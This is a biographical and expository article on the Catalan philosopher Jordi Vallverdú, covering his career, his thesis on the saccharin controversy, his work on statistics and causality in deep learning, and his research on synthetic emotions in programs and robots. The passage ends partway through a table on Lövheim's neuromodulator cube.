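# Jordi Vallverdú: philosopher of computing at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona

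## Education, career and collaborators

Jordi Vallverdú Segura is a Catalan philosopher of science and computing at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB), a public university just outside Barcelona. He studies how computers change the way scientists produce and justify knowledge, and what a machine would need in order to feel or understand anything. He studied scientific disputes before turning to computing, and has done much of his later work with computer scientists and roboticists. UAB credits him with 19 books, more than 47 chapters and more than 106 peer-reviewed papers.

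### Degrees and research stays

Vallverdú earned his first degree, in philosophy, from the Universitat de Barcelona in 1996. He then moved to UAB on a three-year fellowship for trainee researchers, in a project on epistemic values, the standards scientists use to judge whether a claim deserves belief. He completed a master's in the history of science and a doctorate there.

The date of Vallverdú's master's degree is uncertain. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) gives 1999, but the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) records the award on 12 February 2001. *Jordi Vallverdú Segura*, a profile by ICREA, the Catalan research institution that later funded him, also gives 2001. UAB's date is safer because it conferred the degree. The earlier date may reflect a research paper on the sweetener cyclamate that he wrote there in 1999.

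As a doctoral student, Vallverdú was a research fellow at the Wellcome institute for the history of medicine in London in 1997. In 2000 he went to Harvard's Kennedy School of Government as research assistant to Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use scientific advice. He worked out the central concept of his thesis in conversations with her.

He turned to computing soon after his doctorate. In 2002–2003 he held a fellowship as computing assistant to the lecturers of UAB's arts faculty. By 2004 he was giving talks on what he called *tecnopensamientos*, reasoning from or through machines, and in 2005–2006 he began teaching a course on thought and computation.

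In 2011 he also earned a degree in traditional music from the Escola Superior de Música de Catalunya (ESMUC). That October and November he worked in the laboratory of the computer scientist Toyoaki Nishida at Kyoto University, on a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. The stay led to joint work with Nishida's group on human–robot interaction, including a preliminary study of fake empathy. The stay also fitted his interest in Asian philosophy. He published a paper on "the Eastern construction of the artificial mind" that year and later taught a seminar on Eastern thought.

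### The saccharin thesis

Vallverdú defended his doctoral thesis on 27 May 2002. Anna Estany, a philosopher of science who had written on models of scientific change, supervised it with Mercè Izquierdo, who works on science education. The 495-page thesis presents a general theory of scientific controversies and tests it on one long case, the safety of saccharin.

Saccharin, the first synthetic sweetener, is about 300 times as sweet as sugar, and the body excretes nearly all of it. Vallverdú i Segura (2003) recounts in *Marc teòric de les controvèrsies científiques*, his summary of the thesis, that the German chemist Constantin Fahlberg discovered it in 1878, when his bread at supper tasted sweet after a day in Ira Remsen's laboratory. Sugar was then an important source of state revenue in Europe, and the sugar industry attacked its cheaper rival. Critics blamed saccharin for intestinal trouble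 and stunted growth. Governments restricted it, allowed it again when sugar ran short in each world war, and restricted it between the wars.

The thesis concentrates on a later accusation, that saccharin causes cancer. The American ban on cyclamate in 1969 had left saccharin as the only artificial sweetener on the market. In 1977 Canadian studies appeared to link it to bladder cancer in male rats. The Delaney Clause in US law prohibited any food additive that showed any capacity to cause cancer, however small the risk, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sought a complete ban. Diabetics' associations and manufacturers resisted, and the government agreed to a moratorium on the ban, with periodic reviews. Congress closed the matter on 22 December 2000, and saccharin stayed on sale.

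Toxicologists had four kinds of evidence to draw on:

- animal bioassays, which expose rats, mice or other species to the substance;
- short-term tests, which look for genetic damage, often in bacteria or mammalian cells;
- epidemiological studies of disease in human populations;
- structural analyses, which search for molecular features that carcinogens share.

None of these settled the question, and the experts had no agreed rule for ranking one kind above another. *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) lists objections to the 1977 animal evidence: too few animals, extremely high doses, a protocol that changed during the study, and a species whose males seemed unusually prone to bladder tumours. The product also varied, with up to 31 impurities from one manufacturing method and 23 from another, and some researchers suspected an impurity instead of saccharin itself. British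 regulators relied mainly on epidemiology and continental ones on animal tests, while Spain and West Germany thought the evidence too weak for a ban. Vallverdú's companion article, *La difícil consecución de la evidencia científica*, attributes the lack of consensus to the number of disciplines that risk assessment has to combine.

He defines a scientific controversy broadly, as any dispute in which at least one scientific discipline takes part and someone, possibly from outside science, challenges its results, protocols or standing as knowledge. He distinguishes four groups of participants: researchers, the evaluators who assess risks, political managers, and civil society. Each group may argue internally or with any of the others, which gives 15 possible combinations (2⁴ − 1). He calls a dispute involving all four a "controversy of maximum magnitude" and gives saccharin after 1977 as his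 example. Because one dispute usually leads to others among different participants, he proposes studying "controversy fields", which are clusters of linked disputes.

The clusters matter because each dispute in them may end in its own way. From earlier theorists, among them Ernan McMullin, Tom Beauchamp, Allan Mazur and Wiebe Bijker, Vallverdú assembles a list of "closures":

- **Sound argument:** evidence and reasoning decide the matter. Vallverdú adds a variant of his own, *mimetic* closure, in which one authority adopts another's finding without checking it. Within 72 hours of the American ban on cyclamate, Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow, with no tests of their own.
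- **Consensus:** the parties accept certain results as good enough, though no argument is decisive.
- **Procedure:** the dispute counts as over once a pre-arranged process has run its course.
- **Natural death:** the participants die, forget the question or move on to another.
- **Negotiation:** the parties strike a deal that serves their interests. In Mazur's political variant, a policy decision ends the dispute whether or not scientists agree.
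- **Stabilisation:** a technology stops changing once its design comes to seem correct.
- **Redefinition:** the parties conclude that they had posed the problem badly.

In the 2005 article, Vallverdú applies the scheme inconsistently to its own test case. On one page he rules out sound argument as the way the American dispute ended and calls the outcome a consensus with "a kind of natural death". On the next he says the FDA reached a closure by sound argument, which other countries then copied. The two accounts conflict because they describe the same closure, although a field can contain several. He also finds no regular pattern in how controversies begin, develop or finish, so the model can describe disputes but gives little basis for predicting them.

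The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described long periods of "normal science" within a shared framework, or paradigm, which crises occasionally overturn. Vallverdú's broader hypothesis is that normal science is a stream of small controversies, which accumulate and eventually produce the great changes. A single case history can illustrate this hypothesis but hardly test it. He ends the thesis by arguing on ethical grounds that when experts face uncertainty and everyone bears the risk, an assessment that leaves out part of society is incomplete.

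Several of Vallverdú's later interests began here. He and Estany supervised Mónica Delgado's thesis on the stem-cell controversy, which she finished in 2009. The people who assessed saccharin's risks had also disagreed about statistical method. By 2003 Vallverdú was lecturing on the dispute between the two main schools of statistics, and he published a book about it in 2016.

### Present post and the ICREA Acadèmia award

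Vallverdú has taught at UAB since 1999, at first practical classes on the philosophy of science and later courses ranging from ancient thought to digital culture. He became coordinator of the university's philosophy degree in 2018. He also teaches three open online courses on Coursera, which together have more than 200,000 enrolments.

Vallverdú is a professor in UAB's philosophy department. ICREA describes him as "Full Prof. accredited", which refers to a certificate he obtained from the Catalan university quality agency in March 2017. The certificate makes him eligible for a full professorship but is not an appointment to one.

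His CV also gives the title "ICREA Acadèmia Research Professor", which comes from a grant. ICREA started the Acadèmia programme in 2008 for professors at Catalan public universities whose research is active and growing. The grant releases them from teaching for five years. International committees made up entirely of members from outside the Catalan research system choose the recipients based on scientific excellence, leadership and potential for growth. Universitat de Lleida's *ICREA Academia* adds that recipients already hold permanent university posts. By contrast, ICREA itself permanently hires the scientists in its better-known research positions, as Ara reports in *The extraordinary league that attracts the world's best scientists to Catalonia*.

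Vallverdú won his award in the 2019 call, in the humanities. It was worth 200,000 euros, ran from 2020 to 2025, and paid for research on "the epistemology of causality in deep learning", that is, whether AI systems that learn from large amounts of data through layered networks can grasp causes as well as correlations. His book *Causality for Artificial Intelligence* is part of this research. By comparison, the first two projects he directed, on values and language in biotechnology between 2003 and 2005, had 3,900 euros each.

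### Collaborators

His longest partnership is with David Casacuberta, a fellow philosopher at UAB. From 2005 to 2015 the two ran a project on synthetic emotions, meaning emotion-like states or expressions in programs and robots. It produced a series of simulations that began with *The Panic Room*, which they presented in 2007. They have also written together on e-science (research that depends on networked computers and very large datasets) and on machines that show empathy to patients. From 2018 to 2021 they jointly led a project on new ways to produce knowledge in the biomedical sciences.

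Vallverdú's work with the computer scientist Max Talanov drew more on how the brain works. With colleagues, they designed NEUCOGAR, a model of machine emotion based on three neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons work. They then simulated particular brain chemicals, and in 2016 Vallverdú and Talanov published a paper on why life and death might matter for artificial creatures. The two were still writing together in 2025.

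Vallverdú has studied conversation programs with Huma Shah of Coventry University. Shah, Vallverdú and Casacuberta used the 2010 Chatterbox Challenge, an annual web contest for such programs, as a test-bed for synthetic emotions. In a 2016 paper, Shah, Kevin Warwick, Vallverdú and Defeng Wu compared ELIZA, an early chatbot, with modern dialogue systems.

Shah later led CSI-COP, a European Union project in which members of the public investigated whether websites' cookies and mobile apps complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The project ran from January 2020 to August 2023 with a budget of just under two million euros. Vallverdú headed UAB's part, worth 142,125 euros. He says his team's tasks included recruiting the citizen scientists, developing a free online course on data protection, and organising a public café event in Barcelona and round tables for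 parents and teachers.

Gabriele Trovato, a roboticist, worked with Vallverdú on "emotional affordances", the cues in a body, object or setting that invite an emotional response. They published the idea in 2016 and extended it with Lorenzo Jamone in 2018. Rafal Rzepka, who works on computer processing of language, was the lead author of a 2018 paper with Vallverdú and others on recognising emotion in text and emoticons. The two also edited the proceedings of workshops on dialogue systems at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Vallverdú and Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher of AI, edited a 2019 volume on robots that combine several styles of cognition.

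### Editorial work and books

Vallverdú founded the *International Journal of Synthetic Emotions* and was its editor-in-chief from 2010 to 2015. IGI Global published the journal and many of the volumes he edited. He sat on the steering committee of the European conferences on computing and philosophy from 2006 to 2010, chaired the 2009 meeting at UAB and edited its proceedings. He has judged the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots. In 2009 he joined the scientific advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology.

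His main books, written or edited, are these:

- *Una ética de las emociones* (2007): a short book on ethics and emotion. An English edition, *An Ethic of Emotions*, followed in 2013.
- *Bioética computacional* (2009): on the ethics of life in an age of computing.
- *Handbook of Research on Synthetic Emotions and Sociable Robotics* (2009): a large collection, edited with Casacuberta. IGI Global's *Jordi Vallverdú*, the publisher's list of his work, includes two further collections on artificial emotion, from 2012 and 2015.
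- *Thinking Machines and the Philosophy of Computer Science* (2010): an edited volume that ranges from logic to epistemology.
- *¡Hasta la vista, Baby!* (2011): an essay on *tecnopensamientos*.
- *Bayesians Versus Frequentists* (2016): on the philosophical dispute between the two schools of statistics.
- *Philosophical and Methodological Debates in Public Health* (2019): edited with Àngel Puyol and Anna Estany, and close to the concerns of the thesis.
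- *Blended Cognition* (2019): the volume with Müller.
- *SecondDeath* (2025): on experiences of death across technologies, edited with Alger Sans Pinillos and V. Costa. Vallverdú contributed interviews with Kevin Warwick and Neil Harbisson about cyborg life and death.

### Current work

Since September 2024 Vallverdú has led a project on the philosophical applications and limits of generative AI, which is due to run until December 2028. Casacuberta is an investigator, and the collaborators include Estany, Rzepka, Sans Pinillos, Mario Gensollen and Lorenzo Magnani. In March 2025 Vallverdú and I. Redondo published a paper on whether generative AI can understand meaning without a body. Vallverdú has also continued his brain-inspired work. In December 2025 he, Talanov and three co-authors described a synthetic hippocampus for robots, based on the brain structure that supports memory and navigation.

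## Computers, statistics and causality in science

Computers now do many steps of reasoning that researchers once did themselves. Vallverdú has spent two decades asking how this changes scientific evidence and whether a machine that finds patterns in data has also found causes.

### E-science and the data deluge

In *e-Ciencia y Humanidades*, Vallverdú (2009) describes e-science as large-scale computing combined with access to huge, scattered databases and digital platforms for collaboration. He traces the word to John Taylor, who headed Britain's Office of Science and Technology and used it in 1999 for a government investment programme.

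In the same chapter he divides the history of science into three phases, and admits the scheme is rough. From the fourth century BC to the thirteenth century AD, scientists mostly observed nature directly (*in vivo*). From the fourteenth to the twentieth they experimented in laboratories (*in vitro*), and in the twenty-first they work on computers (*in silico*). His mottos for the phases are boots, lab coat and button.

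Vallverdú uses the term "computational epistemology" for the study of computational processes that people use or need to gain knowledge, from AI and robotics to databases, which he argues require a new theory of knowledge. He complained that most philosophers who had described computers as extensions of the human mind or body had not worked out the consequences for knowledge. Two of his examples are statistics, where computers revived methods that were too laborious by hand, and mathematics, where they produced proofs that no person could check line by line.

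He also thinks that computers make discoveries. Vallverdú (2006), in *Choosing between different AI approaches*, gives the example of the Robbins conjecture, which automated reasoning software proved in 1996. The conjecture, from the 1930s, stated that three particular equations are enough to yield all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Another example is Ross King's Robot Scientist, which formed hypotheses about what genes do and ran experiments to test them.

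Vallverdú and Casacuberta discussed the resulting problem of trust in a 2014 paper on the "data deluge", which they summarised for their university in UABDivulga's *La e-ciencia y el diluvio de datos* (2014). A botanist who photographs plants does essentially what a nineteenth-century botanist did with a pencil. But a physicist at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, relies on software to determine whether millions of data points confirm that a particle exists, and she cannot repeat the calculation on paper. At most she can ask an engineer to check the program for serious errors.

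Casacuberta and Vallverdú describe several reactions to this. Some people concluded from the computer proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematics had become an experimental science. (The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match.) Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, went further and predicted that scientists would stop looking for causes and let computers find useful correlations. A more moderate view is that thinking has never taken place only inside the brain. On this view, mathematicians have always used diagrams and slide rules to do part of their work, and they now use computers in the same way.

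The two philosophers leave the question open. The calmer view makes computers seem less strange, but it does not help the physicist decide when to trust a result. Someone who used a slide rule could check the result by redoing the sum by hand.

Vallverdú later rejected Anderson's prediction. He wrote in 2020 that data do not determine their own interpretation, and he warned of spurious correlations in large datasets. A computer that compares enough variables will find some that move together by chance, so someone has to decide which matches are worth testing. He accepts, however, that useful results can come before theory. Engineers built steam engines before anyone knew the laws of thermodynamics, although those laws later helped them build better ones.

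### Bayesian and frequentist statistics

Vallverdú first encountered the dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians over what a probability is while writing his thesis on saccharin. As Vallverdú (2008) explains in *The False Dilemma*, Bayesians treat probability as a person's degree of belief in something, given the information available. Frequentists treat it as the proportion of times an event would occur if someone repeated the same experiment over and over. Bayesianism is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability was published posthumously in 1763. Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed frequentism in the 1920s, and it dominated science for the rest of the century.

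Suppose a laboratory screens chemicals to find those that cause cancer. Its test is positive for 80% of carcinogens and 5% of harmless chemicals. A new sweetener tests positive.

A frequentist considers how often the test would give a positive result if the sweetener were harmless. Here that is only 5% of the time, so by the usual convention the result is "statistically significant" and she rejects the hypothesis that the sweetener is harmless. She does not give a probability that it causes cancer, because it either does or does not, and repeating the experiment cannot change that.

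A Bayesian wants exactly that probability, and to get it she needs a starting estimate, called the prior. Say that 10% of similar chemicals have turned out to be carcinogens. Of 1,000 such chemicals, 100 would be carcinogens, and 80 of those would test positive. Of the 900 harmless ones, 45 would also test positive. So 80 of the 125 positives are carcinogens, or 64%. In symbols:

P(carcinogen | positive) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.64

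The answer depends heavily on the prior. The same test result gives about 14% if she starts from 1%, and about 94% if she starts from 50%. Frequentists object that two honest scientists can therefore draw different conclusions from the same data. Bayesians reply that the 5% threshold is also a choice, and that people misread it. Many would think the frequentist's result means that the sweetener has a 5% chance of being harmless, but with the 10% prior the chance is 36%.

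Vallverdú calls the choice between the two schools a false dilemma because the dictionary definition he uses describes a dilemma as a choice between equally undesirable alternatives. He grants that the philosophical argument is unfinished, but working scientists still have reasons to choose, and he thinks these increasingly favour the Bayesians. Much of the change came from computing. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which approximate a complicated probability distribution by drawing many random samples from it, made realistic Bayesian models practical, and free software made them cheap. The drug company Ciba-Geigy adopted Bayesian methods because the traditional ones kept failing on its routine problems. Other reasons for belonging to a school have little to do with evidence. He quotes the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, who observed that most of their colleagues had joined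 a school through their choice of university, before they knew there were two schools.

Some of his support is weak. He found 869,000 Google results for "Bayesian" against 18,300 for "frequentist", and 3,877 against 124 on the medical database Medline. These counts are a poor measure of use, because researchers who apply the standard method rarely name it, and he concedes that frequentism was still dominant. He also argues that practical success usually leads people to accept the theory behind it, as happened with Copernicus's astronomical tables. Yet he cites an observation that many scientists adopted Bayesian methods without the Bayesian philosophy. The methods' success shows that they are useful but doesn't settle what a probability is.

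His 2016 book, *Bayesians Versus Frequentists*, takes a similar line. The publisher's description presents "heuristic pragmatism" as the book's closing idea and a potential solution to the dispute. Schulte (2016), reviewing the book, reads it as a case for Bayesian superiority and quotes Vallverdú's evolutionary metaphor, in which there is no clear winner but Bayesianism is the fittest for contemporary science. Statisticians have moved towards reconciling the two approaches. Bayarri and Berger, in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, hold that each is essential to the full development of the other. On that view the dilemma is false for a different reason, namely that nobody has to choose between the approaches.

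### Approximate and situated causality

Both schools can measure how strongly two things are associated, but neither measurement alone shows that one causes the other. Deep learning raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In *Approximate and Situated Causality in Deep Learning*, Vallverdú (2020) argues that deep learning systems can still contribute to causal knowledge. He does not formally define "approximate" or "situated", but his argument makes their meanings fairly clear. Causal knowledge is *approximate* when it links factors through indirect correlations, with some uncertainty and without a complete mechanism. It is *situated* when it holds relative to an observer's position, scale and purposes.

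His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because every test relies on background assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. Vallverdú infers that ideas of causality vary with the assumptions of a culture or period.
2. Data do not interpret themselves. Every account of the world simplifies it, just as a map at full scale would be useless.
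3. Deep learning does not work alone. People choose the data, set the goals, define success and judge the results.
4. Established sciences already accept incomplete causal knowledge. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that doctors need not always trace the whole chain from a cause to a disease before they act.
5. So correlations that a deep learning system finds, and that experts then interpret, can count as causal knowledge of an approximate and situated kind.

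The fourth premise is sound, but Hill still wanted to know whether changing one thing would alter the frequency of another, and a correlation does not show that. The third premise limits what the argument can show, because if people supply the goals and the judgement, the causal knowledge belongs to the people and the machine together. The argument supports deep learning as a scientific instrument but does not show that the network itself grasps any causes.

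### Pearl's objection

The 2020 paper argues mainly against Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning. He separates three kinds of question, which an example about smoking can illustrate. Heavy smokers often have yellow stains on their fingers.

- **Association:** is lung cancer more common among people with stained fingers? It is, so P(cancer | stains) is higher than P(cancer | no stains).
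- **Intervention:** would removing the stains prevent cancer? Pearl writes this as P(cancer | do(remove stains)). Scrubbing leaves the risk where it was, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer.
- **Counterfactual:** would this patient, who smoked and fell ill, have stayed healthy if she had never smoked?

A system trained only to find correlations in hospital records could use stained fingers to predict cancer, and would do well as long as nobody interfered. If a health campaign then handed out soap, the stains would disappear without any drop in cancer, and the system would predict too few cases. Correcting the error would require an experiment or a model of what causes what, because more records of the same kind would not help. Pearl therefore holds that human-level AI requires such models as well as data.

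Vallverdú first replies that people supervise deep learning, and people do have such models. This helps only if the supervisors notice that the stains are a by-product of smoking. He also doubts that counterfactuals deserve so much weight. Someone who imagines an alternative world relies on current theory to fill it in, so a wrong theory leads to wrong counterfactuals. He also claims that two thousand years of science show no great gain from them. The warning about wrong theories is fair, but it applies equally to correlations, since theory also guides the choice of what to measure.

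Under the heading "Deep Learning is Already Running Counterfactual Approaches", he says building counterfactuals into algorithms is a good idea but gives no working example. Later he cites a method that ranks the internal filters of an image-recognition network by their counterfactual importance. Such a ranking can explain the network's behaviour, but a doctor cannot learn from it what would happen to a patient.

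Vallverdú finds the work of Hector Zenil and colleagues most promising. They combine deep learning with symbolic computation, counterfactuals and perturbation analysis, using small programs to reconstruct the separate mechanisms that could have produced the data and studying how a system responds when they disturb it. Vallverdú wants to add rules for judging how many causes an explanation needs, how much confidence it deserves, what risks it carries and how well it fits other knowledge, with people checking the process at set points. In effect, he largely concedes Pearl's point, because these proposals add models and interventions to the search for correlations.

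Vallverdú's own test case is the dispute over smoking. Richard Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Fisher, the leading frequentist, dismissed the connection as a false correlation in 1958 and suggested that the same data could even make inhaling look protective. Vallverdú blames Fisher for refusing strong evidence and concludes that the value of counterfactuals is unclear. The case supports his view that prejudice affects what scientists accept as a cause, but it does not count against counterfactuals. Fisher's objection relied on a real difference between correlation and cause, and the way to resolve it was to ask the counterfactual question of whether smokers who gave up would lower their risk.

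By 2024 Vallverdú had moved closer to Pearl's views. According to the published summary of *Causality for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), machines need counterfactual thinking as well as statistics to understand the world. The summary describes combining statistics with causal graphs (diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops) as one of his most promising lines of work, though one with unsolved conceptual problems. In the acknowledgements, Vallverdú thanks Pearl for early suggestions, "even with his criticisms against my position". The book also covers how living things handle causes, as a source of designs for machine learning.

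### Water and the observer's time scale

In *Discussion with Jordi Vallverdú #1*, a recorded conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, Vallverdú explained what he now means by a situated cause. He said that causal relationships are nothing without an agent that finds a pattern. To find one, the agent must first decide, perhaps unconsciously, how long to observe and at what scale, from the quantum to the social.

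His example is a body of water, which looks stable to us even though its bonds constantly break and form again. He put their duration "on the order of femtoseconds", or millionths of a billionth of a second. That is too short for the relevant bonds, the hydrogen bonds between neighbouring molecules, which typically last around a picosecond, or a thousand femtoseconds. Atoms vibrate within a molecule on a scale of femtoseconds, but the strong bonds that hold each molecule together last far longer.

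The example still holds after the correction. In one second, a molecule could lose and replace a hydrogen bond about a trillion times. An observer watching for a few picoseconds would see one bond break and explain it by the jostling of nearby molecules. An observer watching for a minute would see a still surface, because the changes average out, and explain it by the temperature, the pressure and the glass. They would name different causes, but both would be right about the events they had picked out.

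This shows that the causes people report depend on the question they ask and the time they allow. Vallverdú's stronger claim, that there are no causal relationships without an agent, does not follow. Water molecules collided before anything existed to observe them. The two explanations are also compatible, since physicists can derive the liquid's behaviour from how its molecules behave.

The example helps explain his change of mind about counterfactuals. In the same conversation he called them necessary but demanding. Considering how things might have gone otherwise requires first mapping one's surroundings and forming a strategy, which he thinks takes an agent.

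### Cognition without a brain

If causes require an agent, it matters how simple an agent can be. In *Slime mould*, Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017) look for the lower limit of agency in *Physarum polycephalum*. For much of its life, this organism is a single cell with many nuclei and can spread over tens of centimetres. It has no neurons and explores by extending a network of tubes towards food and away from repellent substances.

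Vallverdú and his co-authors, who include Levin and Talanov, review earlier experiments and report no new ones. Researchers had found that the mould shortens the routes between its food sources, uses its own trail as a spatial memory and anticipates regular pulses. It also learns to ignore a harmless repellent, and can pass this habit on to another cell that has never been exposed to the substance.

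The authors use regulation to explain how a cell could do more than react. Metabolism keeps the cell alive. A regulatory subsystem depends on metabolism for its parts, but events outside the cell switch it on, and it then adjusts what the rest of the cell does. Because it responds to some differences and ignores others, it sorts the world into classes. The authors say a signal has "meaning" for the organism when the cell can distinguish it and the distinction helps keep the cell alive. They conclude that regulation is necessary for cognition and that being alive is not sufficient.

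This is the most basic form of situated causality, since the mould's body determines which events can count as signals. But a cell can respond usefully to a cause without representing it as one. The mould needs only to register a pattern in time to anticipate a regular pulse, and registering patterns belongs to the first of Pearl's three levels. The authors also say that the mould evaluates its situation whereas a thermostat merely reacts. Their definition of meaning supports part of this contrast, because a thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence, but the definition does not show that the mould decides anything in a richer sense.

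Their further claim, that slime mould has "proto-consciousness", is much weaker. They describe proto-consciousness as an early mechanism for combining information before a decision, and argue that they could not otherwise explain such complex behaviour. Yet they also invoke Morgan's canon, the rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do, and the chemical oscillators and feedback loops they describe are lower processes. They propose testing the claim by measuring the complexity of the mould's behaviour over time, but do not carry out the test.

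### Machines as partners in science

Vallverdú applies the same reasoning to people, whose bodies and brains also limit what they can notice. In the conversation with Levin, he compares scientists to fighter pilots. A sharp turn can make a trained pilot lose consciousness well before it damages the aircraft, so a plane that flies itself can turn more sharply. He argues that many scientific problems have likewise become too large and complex for groups of people to solve without machines. He already asks ChatGPT to find gaps in an argument, or a counterargument that respects a given set of theorems. He believes this improves thinking, and denies that it is laziness or plagiarism.

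He expects human thinking to continue, as chess did after computers became unbeatable. His main worry is that private companies seeking revenue control most of the investment in generative AI, and he doubts that they will pursue the questions that matter most to him.

This optimism is in tension with his 2020 defence of deep learning, which he called a tool used by experts who interpret and check its results. He now suggests that humans may not be the ones who finally understand reality, and that we might follow a machine's explanation no better than an ant would follow ours. If so, experts could no longer do the checking his earlier argument relied on.

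Mathematics has a partial remedy. When a machine writes a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, so mathematicians can confirm that the proof is valid before they understand it. Scientists still have to test a machine's causal claims about the world by intervening and observing what happens.

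## Synthetic emotions in programs and robots

When a computer finds thousands of patterns in a dataset, someone still has to decide which ones matter. Vallverdú and Casacuberta think that people need emotions to make such decisions and that machines might need synthetic emotions.

### Why a machine might need emotions

In *Emociones sintéticas*, Casacuberta and Vallverdú (2010) define an emotion as a process that rearranges a person's goals and plans according to her values. If a car runs a red light while she is crossing the road to buy a record, fear puts survival ahead of the record, and she jumps clear. They add that part of the reaction must be automatic, so ducking belongs to fear but phoning the police afterwards does not. A feeling must also accompany the reaction. If two people run from the same danger, one in a panic and the other calm, only the first is afraid.

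A machine could recognise an emotion, display one or have one, and the first two do not require the third. A tutoring program could notice from a pupil's voice or face that she is frustrated, and try another approach instead of telling her again that her answer is wrong. Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT from the late 1990s, formed expressions with its ears, eyes, eyebrows and lips, and later responded to people's emotions. Casacuberta and Vallverdú say that Kismet only simulates emotions, and they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison with a computer that simulates a storm but does not get wet.

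Casacuberta and Vallverdú take their main reason for building synthetic emotions from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He studied patients with damage to the prefrontal lobe who kept their memory and reasoning but could not run their daily lives. One office worker would begin a letter, get up to tidy the files, make a phone call, then start a report and drop it before the end of the first page. Damasio argues that people remember their options together with the feelings those options once caused, and that without those feelings no task seems more pressing than another. Casacuberta and Vallverdú conclude that intelligence requires motivation, which in turn requires emotion.

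Damasio's cases support this conclusion for human brains, but a machine might set its priorities in some other way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranked its moves by a numerical score. The two philosophers admit that it played superbly but say it was not intelligent in the broad sense. They would need to show that broad intelligence requires emotion and not just a better scoring system.

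Their other reason is practical. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people are polite to computers. For example, students judged a computer course less harshly when they filled in the evaluation on the machine that had taught them. Schematic faces also gave a stronger impression of personality than detailed ones. For such practical purposes, Casacuberta and Vallverdú think it doesn't matter whether the machine feels anything. But they think simulation adds little to a theory of emotion, so they also want to create artificial systems with basic states of pain and pleasure.

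### The Panic Room and its successors

The two had already begun trying to build such states from the bottom up. They followed the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that engineers should start with simple machines that react to their surroundings and add complexity later. They treated emotions as alarm systems and reduced them to two "protoemotions", pain and pleasure, which were negative and positive signals in the programs.

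The Panic Room (2008) simulated a room that monitors itself. Its task was to detect a dangerous event and react:

1. Sensors reported on the surroundings.
2. The system labelled each report as positive or negative.
3. The label changed how the system processed later reports.
4. The label also set off a response that the designers had built in.

The third step distinguishes the room from a smoke alarm, which treats each reading the same way regardless of earlier ones. The room's negative signal changed how it handled later readings, much as a frightened person who hears a creak in the night listens differently to the next one.

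TPR 2.0 (2009) had a clearer display and a database that stored every path through the simulation, whether generated by a person or the program. It also had a small memory, which its designers saw as a step from fixed reactions towards learning by experience. The Game of Emotions (2011) explored how complex emotions might emerge from pain and pleasure. It used genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a solution, keep those that perform best, and combine or alter them to produce the next generation. In *From Computational Emotional Models to HRI* (2013), Vallverdú, Casacuberta Sevilla and Nishida's group applied some of the results to human–robot interaction.

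Casacuberta and Vallverdú judged the first simulation a success. It showed that two kinds of signal can regulate a simple system, but not that the system felt pain. They distinguish a "synthetic emotion", which has all the core properties of a biological emotion, from a protoemotion, which has only some. The room's negative signal redirected behaviour, as pain does, but nothing in the design supplied the feeling that their 2010 definition requires.

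They also came to accept that positive and negative signals alone could not explain cooperation, shame, guilt or pride, which depend on the rules of a group. In *A Computational, Cognitive, and Situated Framework for Emotional Social Simulations*, Vallverdú and Casacuberta (2017) reviewed the earlier programs and argued for simulating societies next. Their plans drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's "metanorms", under which players punish both cheats and anyone who lets a cheat go free. At that stage they had described the model's parts and sketched its control algorithm.

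### Emotion in chatbots

Vallverdú used conversation programs to study the display of emotion in systems that other people had built. The annual Chatterbox Challenge, a contest for these programs, was loosely based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden partner. In *Chatterbox Challenge 2005*, Shah, who was one of that year's judges, counts more than a hundred entries and finds that very few gave the illusion of understanding language.

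Vallverdú, Shah and Casacuberta (2010), in *Chatterbox challenge as a test-bed for synthetic emotions*, examined transcripts of entries from 2005 up to the tenth contest, which ran from March to June 2010, to see whether the programs could express emotion in their answers. On the whole, the programs had got little further than ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of 1966. None had academic or industry funding, and Vallverdú and his colleagues suggest that academic researchers may have been wrong to ignore Turing's test as an engineering challenge.

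The sample consisted of amateur programs, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could have built in 2010. The programs also long predate large language models, which write fluent emotional dialogue. Judging the answers was partly a matter of taste, since one judge may find a reply inappropriate and another find it funny. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a program could display emotion.

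### NEUCOGAR and the chemistry of emotion

Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues (2016) tried to build emotion into the way a machine works. *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems* presented NEUCOGAR, their design based on neuromodulators. The same mechanism was to regulate the whole machine, as they believe it does in people, with no separate emotion module attached to a finished reasoning system.

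They started from a cube that the Swedish researcher Hugo Lövheim proposed in 2012, whose three axes are the levels of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. Lövheim associates serotonin with confidence and satisfaction, dopamine with reward and motivation, and noradrenaline with attention and vigilance. He placed eight basic emotions from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins at the corners.

| Emotion | Serotonin | Dopamine | Noradrenaline |
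|---|---|---|---|
| Shame or humiliation | low | low | low |
| Distress or anguish | low | low | high |
| Fear or terror | low | high | low |
| Anger or rage | low | high | high |
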